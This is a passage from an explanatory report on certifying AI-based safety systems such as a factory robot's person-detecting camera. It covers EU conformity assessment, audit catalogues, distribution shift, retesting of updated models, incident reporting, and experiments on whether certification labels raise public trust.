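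When the law requires an examination, the state also oversees the examiners. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, each member state has a notifying authority that evaluates and monitors its notified bodies. The authority may leave this work to the national accreditation body. A notified body may not make, sell or use the products it assesses, or offer consultancy that compromises its independence. Its assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. According to the regulation's preamble, other member states can object to a new body before it starts work.

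Each layer checks the competence of the layer below but does not repeat its work. For example, an assessor who watches an audit of the camera will not rerun the 3,000 approaches. The system is therefore better at catching a careless examiner than a gap in what all examiners know. If nobody in the field has a good method for testing learned functions, the certificate will mean little even when every layer does its job properly.

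Such a gap is plausible for machinery, because few examiners can have had much practice with AI-based safety systems. The minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) record a standards representative's impression that few machines use them. The notified bodies had set up a working group on these systems but had not yet decided which of their permanent groups would take over the subject.

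### Certificates for products, companies and people

A product certificate applies to a particular product, such as one model of camera. A management-system certificate applies to a company, and the most relevant one here is for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. A certificate for a person, such as a functional safety engineer, typically shows that the person has passed an examination and has relevant experience. This helps a factory decide whom to hire, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineer's next project will go well.

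An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests to how an organization manages AI, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about a product. Suppose the camera's maker decides that one miss in 100 approaches is acceptable. It records its reasons, tests the camera, finds one miss in 150 and has a manager approve the result. An auditor would find the risk assessment, threshold, test and approval all in order, even though the camera would miss somebody about every 15 hours at ten approaches an hour.

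The auditor could object that the risk assessment was poor, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate to cite. Auditors also check only a sample of a company's records, so in a company with many products they may never open the file on this camera. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not let a company put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers could mistake it for certification of the product.

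ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets additional requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. These requirements should exclude auditors who don't understand machine learning, but the audits still don't test models.

A management certificate still has some value to a buyer. If two cameras did equally well in the same test, a factory could reasonably prefer the one whose maker has a working procedure for investigating reported misses and warning other customers.

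### The assessment EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has several routes to the market for high-risk systems, set out in Article 43.

| System | Route | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in gas or water supply | Internal control | None |
| Biometric systems | Internal control if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | Sometimes |
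| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product law |
| Products in Section B, such as machinery, cars and aircraft | The sector's own procedure | Depends on the sector |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality system, technical file and development process against the Act and signs a declaration. A learned function that regulates pressure in a gas network could cause an explosion, yet its provider may assess it alone. The Act requires outside examination most consistently where a product law already required it, so the requirement doesn't always match the danger.

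Most programs that mark suspected tumours need assessment by a notified body under the medical device rules. From August 2028, that body will also assess them against the AI Act. It can inspect the training and test data and ask for further tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If it accepts the maker's figures, it does not have to run its own tests or draw the fresh random sample that TÜV AUSTRIA's method requires.

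The factory's camera follows the Machinery Regulation, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B. Until harmonised standards cover its learned function, its maker must use a notified body and can choose among three procedures:

- **Type examination.** The notified body examines the design and a specimen of the camera. The maker then ensures that every camera it produces matches the specimen.
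- **Full quality assurance.** The notified body approves and monitors the maker's quality system for design, production and testing.
- **Unit verification.** The notified body examines an individual product, which suits machines built singly.

In a type examination, someone outside the company examines this model of camera. Full quality assurance is closer to a management-system certificate, since the notified body mainly judges the maker's ability to do its own checks. In all three cases, the notified body's identification number follows the CE mark, so a buyer can see that an outside body took part but must ask for the documents to learn what it examined.

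Once standards are available, a maker may be able to do without a notified body, depending on whether the camera counts as "self-evolving". The preamble to the European Union's regulation exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A camera with frozen weights has stopped learning, but nobody programmed its rule for recognising people. The preamble also lists opacity and dependence on data among the reasons for requiring outside assessment, and both apply to a frozen network. The preamble therefore supports Intertek's broad reading better than the phrase "self-evolving" does by itself.

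There is still no official guidance on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that the machinery expert group endorsed four chapters of the new guide on 5 November 2026, but none of them covers these functions.

Under the preamble, a robot also doesn't need a new outside assessment merely because it contains a camera that has already had one. This avoids paying twice for the same examination. But the robot's manufacturer has to assess how high the camera is mounted and whether a pillar blocks its view, which the camera's examiner may never see. If the factory builds the installation for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer and must do this assessment itself.

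### The supply of notified bodies

Member states have probably designated few bodies under the AI Act, though the number is unclear. The European Union's 2026 amendment lists delays in national arrangements for conformity assessment as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, was still tracking which countries had named the authorities the Act requires.

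The amendment is meant to speed up the designation of assessment bodies. A body that already assesses medical devices can apply through a single procedure where the medical device law provides for one. It may also assess AI systems without a separate designation for 18 months from July 2026, if its existing notification shows that it meets certain requirements of the Act. That period ends about six months before the Act's rules for medical devices apply in August 2028, so it mainly helps manufacturers who want an early assessment. Enough bodies will need to have full designations by the time those rules apply.

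Those designations will specify which product laws and types of AI they cover, using codes listed in a new annex to the Act. Systems that process images, text, sound or structured data have separate codes. A company that supplies hospitals with image-processing AI will therefore have to check that a notified body's designation covers both medical devices and image processing.

In April 2025 Ireland asked whether a machine with AI would need two notified bodies, one under machinery law and one under the AI Act, and the European Commission could not yet answer. The amendment has since moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act no longer requires a separate assessment. A manufacturers' association also asked whether late standards would excuse a product from outside assessment. The Commission said they would not, so delays in standardisation increase the demand for notified bodies.

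### TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate

TÜV AUSTRIA sells a voluntary product certificate that includes a performance test. According to the company's website, auditors go through the requirements, read the documentation and interview the developers. They then inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. If the system passes, the company issues the certificate and follows up with regular audits.

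The audit catalogue has three pillars. The first, secure software development, includes whether an intruder could replace the camera's weights. The second contains the functional requirements, including the statistical test. The third, ethics and data privacy, includes whether the factory could use the camera's images to track individual workers. Schweighofer and colleagues divide the second pillar into 13 sections and list typical faults from their audits. The table gives one fault for each section.

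| Section | A fault the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Use case | A simple rule written by an expert would have done the job |
| Quality requirements and risk | Nobody considered users who might try to manipulate the system |
| Application domain | The definition left out technical details of how the data were recorded |
| Data collection | Data for different parts of the domain came from different websites, which can give away the answer |
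| Data analysis | The dataset contained many duplicates |
| Data preparation | Developers turned categories into numbers in a way that did not suit the model |
| Model development | The test set was too small to support a conclusion |
| Quantitative inspection | Developers skipped the statistical test or based it on wrong assumptions |
| Qualitative inspection | Developers looked at the successes and overlooked the failures |
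| Explainability | A method showed the model focusing on the middle of the object, and developers trusted it too much |
| Operation | Nobody watched for distribution shift |
| Failure handling | The system kept no record of when its fallback took over |
| Documentation | There was no history of changes |

The list is fairly good evidence that an outside audit finds problems developers have missed. Several of the faults, such as a test set that is too small, would make a developer's own performance figure worthless. But the list comes from the company that sells the audits, and it gives only examples, so it cannot show how often an audit changes the outcome.

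Schweighofer and colleagues use "certification" to mean a statement that a system conforms to their catalogue. As they state, TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate is not accredited, and it is not the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires. They expect the approach to satisfy the coming standards, but a manufacturer that holds the certificate today would still need a notified body wherever the law requires one.

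According to the same paper, the accredited schemes then available concentrated on management practices or on single aspects of performance, because the technical questions were still being researched. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can come from a body that an accreditor supervises, but it gives a buyer little information about the camera. TÜV AUSTRIA's unaccredited scheme provides much more information about the system it certifies. Schweighofer and colleagues expect accredited schemes with more technical content before the AI Act's assessments become mandatory.

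It is also uncertain whether the scheme covers functions that can kill. The 2021 edition covered only low-criticality applications, in which a failure could do only limited harm, so it excluded the robot's camera. TÜV AUSTRIA now presents the framework as suitable for safety-critical applications, although it still certifies only supervised learning.

### Other schemes

Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, also bases certification on criticality but in the opposite direction, with requirements that increase as criticality rises. In its proposal, criticality depends on how badly a system could harm people or their rights and how much freedom they have to avoid its effects. Systems of low criticality would need no certificate, to spare developers pointless work. The camera would rank high on both factors because it guards an arm that can kill and the worker cannot choose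 another camera. TÜV AUSTRIA's 2021 catalogue therefore offered certificates mostly for systems that would need them least under the German proposal.

Both positions are reasonable, since the network asks where society needs certificates, while TÜV AUSTRIA had to decide where its auditors could responsibly sign one. The difference between their answers is a problem for the fifth premise, because attestation is hardest to provide where people need it most.

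*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme developed in Switzerland by university researchers and a certification company. The scheme draws on existing documents and collects technical methods for checking AI systems. These methods help because an auditor cannot check a requirement that a camera be "robust" until someone names a method, such as measuring how the miss rate changes as the image darkens.

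Given a collection of methods, one auditor might darken the images and another might add random noise, and the same camera could pass one test and fail the other. Two certificates are comparable only if the scheme specifies the method and the pass mark as well as the property.

The best-known public catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, developers assess the risks, set targets, describe their measures and argue that the measures are sufficient. The result resembles a safety case and has the same weakness, since a developer can set an easy target and argue well that the system meets it.

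Fraunhofer's catalogue requires a clear definition of what is being assessed, with the AI component treated as part of a larger system. For the factory, this would mean assessing the camera together with the arm and its controller. That is sensible, because a camera that recognises a worker in time does not help if the arm stops too late. Since anyone can read the catalogue, a critic can check what an auditor should have asked. TÜV AUSTRIA's full catalogue is not public, so a buyer has to take more of its certificate on trust.

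*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a guide to checking AI in public services by public audit offices from several European countries, lists too much attention to numerical measures at the expense of compliance and fairness as a risk. TÜV AUSTRIA is more concerned about impressive documents without valid measurements. They disagree less than it seems, because an audit office may be examining a decision about benefits, where a lawful procedure is part of what citizens are owed, while a worker in front of a moving robot arm needs to know the system's miss rate.

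### What trial audits found

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried out Fraunhofer's catalogue on EmoPy, an open-source program that classifies emotions from faces, as used in the interactive film RIOT. The system seemed a good candidate because its code was public and fairly small, and articles explained how the developers had selected the model.

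However, nobody maintained EmoPy any more. The original developers answered questions, but the auditors had to take everything else from existing documents. They found the catalogue gave the evaluation a useful structure but could be cumbersome and slow to apply. They also concluded that an audit depends heavily on complete documentation.

Autischer and colleagues describe this as work in progress, and the film installation they audited poses no danger, so the trial is little evidence of how well the catalogue would detect a dangerous camera. It does show that access has limits, because the auditors could inspect any line of the program yet still needed people who knew why it was built that way. Similarly, an assessor who had the factory camera's weights but not its makers' cooperation could measure the miss rate, but could not easily find out which workers the makers had forgotten to photograph.

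In *AI Assessment in Practice* (2024), Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues also tested the Swiss project's methods on real applications, tracking the requirements in Jira, a project-management tool. This tracking suits a product that changes often, because developers can see which requirements a change affects and repeat those checks. It also makes the developers' own records central to the evidence, so an outside auditor has to verify that the records match the product.

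None of these trials measured whether systems that pass go on to fail less often than systems that don't, which would be the most useful thing to know. Measuring this would take many audited systems and years of accident records. An easier experiment would be to give several auditors the same two cameras, one deliberately made worse, and see whether they all refuse to certify the worse one. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust requires that kind of sensitivity, and a certification body could demonstrate it before selling any certificates.

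### A sample certificate for the camera

The certificate below is invented, and more informative than most. It assumes that a certification company tested the finished camera on random samples.

| Line on the certificate | What a reader may conclude | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by an independent certification company | Someone other than the maker examined the camera | The issuer understands machine learning |
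| Accreditation: none | No accreditation body supervises this scheme | The examination was poor |
| Model C3, software 4.1, with a checksum of the weights | The result belongs to exactly this network | Version 4.2 performs as well |
| Meets the issuer's catalogue, second edition | The camera satisfied a fixed list of requirements | It satisfies the Machinery Regulation |
| For adults on foot in high-visibility vests, in light above 200 lux | The result covers these people and conditions | The camera detects a wheelchair user, or grey overalls at dusk |
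| No misses in 3,000 approaches, sampled at random in three factories | The examiners tested the finished camera in real use | It will do as well in a factory unlike those three |
| Fewer than one miss in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence | A camera at or above that miss rate had at most a 5% chance of passing | The camera is safe enough to guard the arm alone |
| Date of issue | The statement held on that day | It still holds |

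At the April 2025 machinery meeting, a trade union research institute pointed out that some detection systems require workers to wear special "detectable" clothing. A manufacturer can improve its camera's score by limiting the certified domain to workers who wear this clothing, and the certificate will still be accurate. But detection then depends partly on the worker, and the certificate doesn't cover someone who forgets the clothing, even though the machine's arm can still hit them.

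At ten approaches an hour, a camera just inside the limit on misses would miss someone about once every 100 hours, far more often than SIL 2 allows for a camera that is the only protection. If the factory keeps its light curtain, the certificate is good evidence that the camera adds protection. If a manager removes the light curtain because the camera is certified, the arm could keep moving towards a worker about once every four days of continuous operation.

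## How long a certificate holds

Many certificates have an expiry date. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in a regulated product and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. In the factory camera example, the certificate covered software version 4.1 and adults in high-visibility vests. It could stop applying much sooner if the factory bought different vests or the manufacturer installed version 4.2. The fifth premise of the argument for certification requires an independent body to keep its attestation current when either the software or the conditions of use change.

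### When the surroundings change

If every worker in the 3,000 test approaches wore an orange vest and the factory then switches to yellow ones, the certificate's wording still applies, because both are high-visibility vests. But nobody has measured how often the camera misses a worker in yellow. This kind of change from the test conditions is called distribution shift, and it has three main forms.

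| Form | What changes | At the robot | With a tumour-marking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but not the right answer for each | Yellow vests replace orange ones | The hospital buys a new scanner |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | A new layout brings people near the arm twice as often | A clinic for patients with symptoms starts screening healthy people |
| Concept shift | The right answer for the same input | A new arm takes longer to stop, so the camera must react to people further away | Doctors start treating a kind of growth they used to ignore |

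Label shift can be dangerous even if the camera's miss rate stays the same. If people approach the arm twice as often, the camera will miss twice as many of them.

In hospitals, the effects can be large. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), ran a commercial program on three years of images from a British screening service, covering 55,916 attendees. At its preset threshold, the program would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5% the service had recalled. Adjusting the threshold to local images lowered the program's figure to 13%. When the service upgraded the software on its X-ray equipment, the unchanged program's recall rate roughly tripled.

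A broader study, *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), trained four kinds of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, transport and finance, and tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how much the models declined, and financial data probably change faster than people's appearance.

Some shifts in a model's data do little harm. Kore and colleagues (2024) found that a chest X-ray model's overall performance stayed fairly stable when COVID-19 changed the images it received. Other shifts can be corrected by retraining. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of about 143,000 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts deaths, and found that retraining it when a monitor detected drift improved its predictions during the pandemic.

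None of these studies gives a rate of decay that a certifier could use to calculate an expiry date. The mammography program's results changed after a single upgrade, so a certifier would learn more by asking what has changed than by asking how many years have passed.

### Monitoring for drift

The most direct way to notice a decline is to keep measuring performance, but that requires correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. A factory that keeps its light curtain gets them easily, because the curtain detects people whom the camera misses. A hospital may wait years to learn that a scan marked as clear contained a tumour.

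Where right answers are scarce, Schweighofer and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs instead. Write err*ₚ*(*f*) for the average error of a learned function *f* under the tested conditions *p*, and err_*q*(*f*) for its error under new conditions *q*. Then

|err*ₚ*(*f*) − err_*q*(*f*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* assign to any set of inputs. If the new conditions are close to the old ones, the error cannot have changed much.

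For rare failures, though, "close" has to mean extremely close. If one approach in 50 is now by someone in a yellow vest, *d* is about 0.02. If a camera used to miss one approach in 1,000 and now also misses everyone in a yellow vest, it misses about one in 48. At ten approaches an hour, that is a miss every five hours instead of every 100. To guarantee that the miss rate had at most doubled, a monitor would have to show that *d* was no more than 0.001, which would take a very large sample of images.

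The inequality also assumes that the right answer for each image stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept shift. For example, if the factory installs an arm that takes longer to stop, the images may look the same even though the right answer for some of them has changed.

Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of features, then apply statistical tests to see whether recent features differ from earlier ones. After an alarm, someone must test the camera on a small set of recent, labelled images, because the alarm does not prove that the camera is performing worse. Meanwhile, the factory needs a fallback, such as slowing the arm or returning control to the light curtain.

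### Retesting a retrained model

If the check confirms the problem, the manufacturer can retrain the network with images of yellow vests. The retrained version 4.2 may recognise yellow vests but miss more orange ones, because networks can lose earlier abilities when they train on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The old test can't rule this out, because its result applies only to the weights in version 4.1. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore require an updated model to undergo the same assessments as its predecessor, including a test on a fresh sample.

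A manufacturer that keeps submitting updates may eventually get a bad one through by luck, even if each one is tested on fresh samples. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall chance of this at 5%, though they describe the work as ongoing research.

In fixed-sequence testing, examiners test each version at the full 5% level but stop permanently at the first failure. The first inadequate version has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, no later version is tested. But even a camera ten times better than the limit fails about one test in four, so five such versions in a row would all pass less than a quarter of the time.

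The fallback procedure lets testing continue after a failure. Examiners divide the 5% among a planned number of versions. If a version passes, they add the level it was tested at to the next version's share, and if it fails, that level is lost. The table assumes five versions with equal shares.

| Version | Permitted chance of a false pass | Approaches required without a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
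| 4.1 | 1% | about 4,600 | Pass |
| 4.2 | 2% | about 3,900 | Pass |
| 4.3 | 3% | about 3,500 | Fail |
| 4.4 | 1% | about 4,600 | Pass |
| 4.5 | 2% | about 3,900 | Not yet tested |

The examiners must settle the shares in advance, which is easier for a yearly update than for a weekly one.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a tumour-marking program can ask the Food and Drug Administration to review future changes together with the original product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

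1. **The planned modifications.** For example, the manufacturer will retrain the program to read images from two more models of scanner.
2. **The method for developing, validating and releasing them.** This could specify fresh scans from five hospitals and the lowest acceptable detection rate.
3. **An assessment of their impact.** The manufacturer might weigh the benefit to patients examined on the new scanners against the risk of missing more tumours on the old ones.

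Once the FDA has authorised the product with its plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without filing a new application each time. The changes must be specific enough to test, so "improve accuracy" would be too vague. They must also keep the program within its intended use, so detecting a different disease would need a new application. The FDA issued a final version of this guidance in December 2024 and another in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the December version kept most of the draft but extended it from machine learning to AI in general.

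Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the rule for accepting updates instead of each update. This is sensible if the rule includes a demanding test on new data. But no outsider has to see the results before release, so patients depend on the manufacturer to apply its own test honestly.

### What EU law counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A change after sale is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

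The European Commission's *Article 43* page also says that when a system continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical file. A scan reader with frozen weights that its manufacturer retrains every year may not "continue to learn" in this sense. Its planned updates could still avoid a new assessment, because the general definition of a substantial change already excludes planned changes.

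Under the EU guidance that CERRE cites, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. This saves less work for a learned function than for ordinary software, because retraining can change every weight. The manufacturer could reuse the old test of the camera's housing but would have to measure the miss rate again.

One of CERRE's examples shows how a planned update to one manufacturer's product can make another manufacturer's product less reliable. In a hospital, one program rates patients' risk before surgery, and another manufacturer's program uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first manufacturer releases a planned, permitted update that makes its program more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program, though unchanged, now receives ratings unlike those in its own tests (a distribution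 shift) and may perform worse.

Manufacturers can also choose how many future changes to include in the initial assessment. A broad plan avoids later assessments, but the assessor must then judge versions that don't exist yet. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment, and CERRE recommended that the guidelines include lists of changes that do and do not.

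The factory's camera comes under the Machinery Regulation, which defines "substantial modification" more narrowly. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists three conditions that must all be met: the original manufacturer did not plan the change, the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the risk is serious enough to require further protective measures, such as new guards. An update the manufacturer had planned would therefore not be a substantial modification, even if it doubled the camera's miss rate. A notified body that had examined the camera's type would still have to approve changes that could affect the camera's conformity, which partly closes this gap. If the factory retrained the camera itself and the change met all three conditions, the factory would take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

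### Software updates in vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The manufacturer shows an approval authority that it can manage updates properly. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021).
2. The manufacturer assesses whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval. itemis' *UNECE R156* explains that this applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly.
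3. If the update does affect the approval, the manufacturer asks the authority to extend it.
4. The manufacturer records which software versions belong to the approved configuration, under an identification number called an RXSWIN.

An investigator can then find out which version of a pedestrian detector was in a car when it crashed. But the management certificate shows only that the manufacturer handles updates in an orderly way, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organization manages its AI in an orderly way. How thoroughly anyone retests the detector depends on the separate rules for the driving function.

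### Learning from incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act generally requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Medical device law has its own reporting rules for injuries, and the Commission must write matching requirements for machinery. The European Union's 2026 amendment dropped a planned mandatory template for monitoring after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

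A serious incident generally means harm has occurred. If the camera misses a worker and the light curtain stops the arm in time, the manufacturer does not have to report it, even if this happens every day. In 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not near misses.

Reporting systems built around single events are also poor at detecting gradual decline. If a device that reads scans slowly starts to miss more tumours, each miss may not look like a malfunction on its own. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events for roughly 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and judged it insufficient for assessing their safety.

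The National Academies' proposal for an independent body would address part of this problem. The body would receive reports of crashes and near misses and analyse their causes, and companies would have to upgrade deployed systems to remove those causes. A committee of experts would also revise the test scenarios to reflect recent failures, and randomise them so that manufacturers could not design a system around a known test. One factory's near miss with a crouching worker could then lead to a better test for every camera. However, the body could only analyse near misses that somebody noticed, and a camera doesn't record people it has failed to recognise, so the reports would have to come from light curtains, other sensors or the workers themselves.

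### Does retesting delay safety fixes?

Manufacturers can object that recertification leaves people exposed to faults that engineers have already fixed. If version 4.1 misses crouching workers and version 4.2 corrects this, a three-month assessment keeps the faulty version in use for three more months. A manufacturer may even leave a known weakness unfixed to avoid the expense of recertification.

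But updates can introduce faults too. In October 2021, Tesla released a version of its driver-assistance software that caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. The company withdrew it within about a day and later recalled 11,704 cars. A fix may also fail. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after the company updated its software to prevent this.

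The objection is strongest against a rule that treats all changes alike. Returning to an earlier tested version, slowing the arm or restoring the light curtain can reduce the danger at once, without a test of new weights. An aircraft in flight or a ventilator can't just be switched off, so it needs a backup that has already been tested. A retrained network should wait for its own test, but the wait could be short. If a hundred factories ran version 4.2 in the background while their existing protection stayed in control, they would collect 3,000 approaches in about three hours, though the test should last at least a full day to include the night shift. Most of the delay would then come from paperwork and the queue for a notified body, and a change plan agreed in advance could shorten both.

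The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for a camera with a second protective device beside it, because that device reveals when the camera's miss rate has risen and protects workers during a retest. If the camera works alone, an injury may be the first sign that its certificate no longer holds.

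## Do certificates make people more willing to rely on AI?

A valid, up-to-date certificate for the factory's camera adds nothing to reliance if the people around the robot would behave the same way without it. The sixth premise of the argument for certification is that a certificate makes people more willing to rely on the system. Winter and colleagues assumed this effect, and psychologists and marketing researchers have since tried to measure it, with conflicting results. Most of the results come from studies in which people read about imaginary systems, few of which could physically injure anyone.

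### Experiments in which a label raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 lay people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents, whose ages and genders matched the census. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system, and their willingness to use it, from 0 to 100. They then read about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same two systems again, imagining that both had earned the label.

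With the label, average trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58, and willingness to use them rose from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes systems, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. These effects are small to medium, with a Hedges' *g* (the difference in standard deviations) between 0.27 and 0.51. People still trusted the labeled high-stakes systems less than the unlabeled low-stakes ones.

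The study's design may exaggerate the effect. Participants read about a label and then answered the same questions again, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected higher numbers. No comparison group answered twice without seeing a label. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, although the researchers ran the study independently.

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues avoided the first problem by showing a label to only some participants. Their first two experiments described an imaginary program called MyJob that screens job applications. The third added programs that assess university applications or recommend music and television series. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how competent and how well-intentioned they thought the system was, and whether they intended to use it. The table gives the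 difference between the groups with and without a label.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Competence | Good intentions | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and messages | Simple seal | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple seal | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | Seal listing seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
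| 3 | 846, broadly representative of the UK | Seal listing seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The third experiment is the most informative because of its sample. The same seal had effects less than half as large as in the second experiment. The average intention to use a labelled system was 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was still undecided.

Participants who saw no label in that experiment also read that the system "has not received a certification label", because the researchers wanted everyone to know that such labels existed. Some of the difference may therefore be a penalty for lacking a label rather than a gain from having one. The result applies best to a market in which certificates are already common.

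The third experiment provides more direct evidence of such a penalty. Participants rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one. They judged the unlabelled system 0.30 points less competent than people who had seen no labelled system did, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. Certificates might therefore shift reliance from unlabelled products to labelled ones, and increase total reliance by less than the gains for labelled products suggest. Winter and colleagues predicted broad public acceptance of the technology, which would require total reliance to rise.

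A label with more than one grade can also lower trust in the product that carries it. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025) and *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (2026), the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer tested graded labels, including a traffic-light design, on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. About 100 people took part in each experiment. They trusted products with better grades more, and in the second experiment they also intended to use them more. They rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling grade.

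That last finding shows a weakness of pass-or-fail certificates. If the factory's camera failed its examination, the manufacturer could sell it without a certificate, and buyers might assume it was average. Scharowski and colleagues point out that nobody can tell a product that failed a voluntary audit from one that never had one. Compulsory grades would warn buyers about a weak camera, but manufacturers would have less reason to support them.

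### Experiments in which a certificate made little difference

In an online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data to guard against searching for a favourable result afterwards.

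*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured what people chose as well as their attitudes. It asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group read only a basic description of an AI adviser called FinBot. A second group read that TÜV had certified it, and a third read that a mathematical proof had shown it worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

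| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with a TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI groups in trust (*p* = 0.52) and in money (*p* = 0.54) could easily be due to chance. People who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better than people who read only the basic description, but they did not trust it more. The researchers then told participants that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This news affected their trust much more than the kind of assurance they had read about. The sample was large enough to detect a modest effect of the certificate but could have missed a small one.

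The certificate's wording may explain part of this result. Participants read that the certificate showed that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read only that experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. The disclaimer is a plausible cause of the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it was the cause. Certifiers may persuade fewer people if they state a certificate's limits than if they leave them out.

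Experiments on vehicles are scarce. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios. The choice of word made no significant difference to those judgements, but participants who read "trustworthy" thought the technology easier to use and more benevolent. This suggests that a label can make a car seem more benevolent without changing what people think of its behaviour on the road. The experiment involved no certificate, however, so it is only indirect evidence on whether certificates make people more willing to rely on AI.

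### The issuer, the wording and the stakes

Who issues a certificate seems to matter more than anything else about it. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran conjoint experiments with 203 Germans. Such experiments vary several features of a product at once to measure how much each one affects people's ratings. The certifying organisation contributed most to perceived trustworthiness, the criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification made almost no difference.

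When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. This could be a problem for commercial certifiers such as TÜV AUSTRIA, although people may not think of a body they know from car inspections as an ordinary company. TÜV is well known in Germany for those inspections, but its name still did not raise trust in FinBot.

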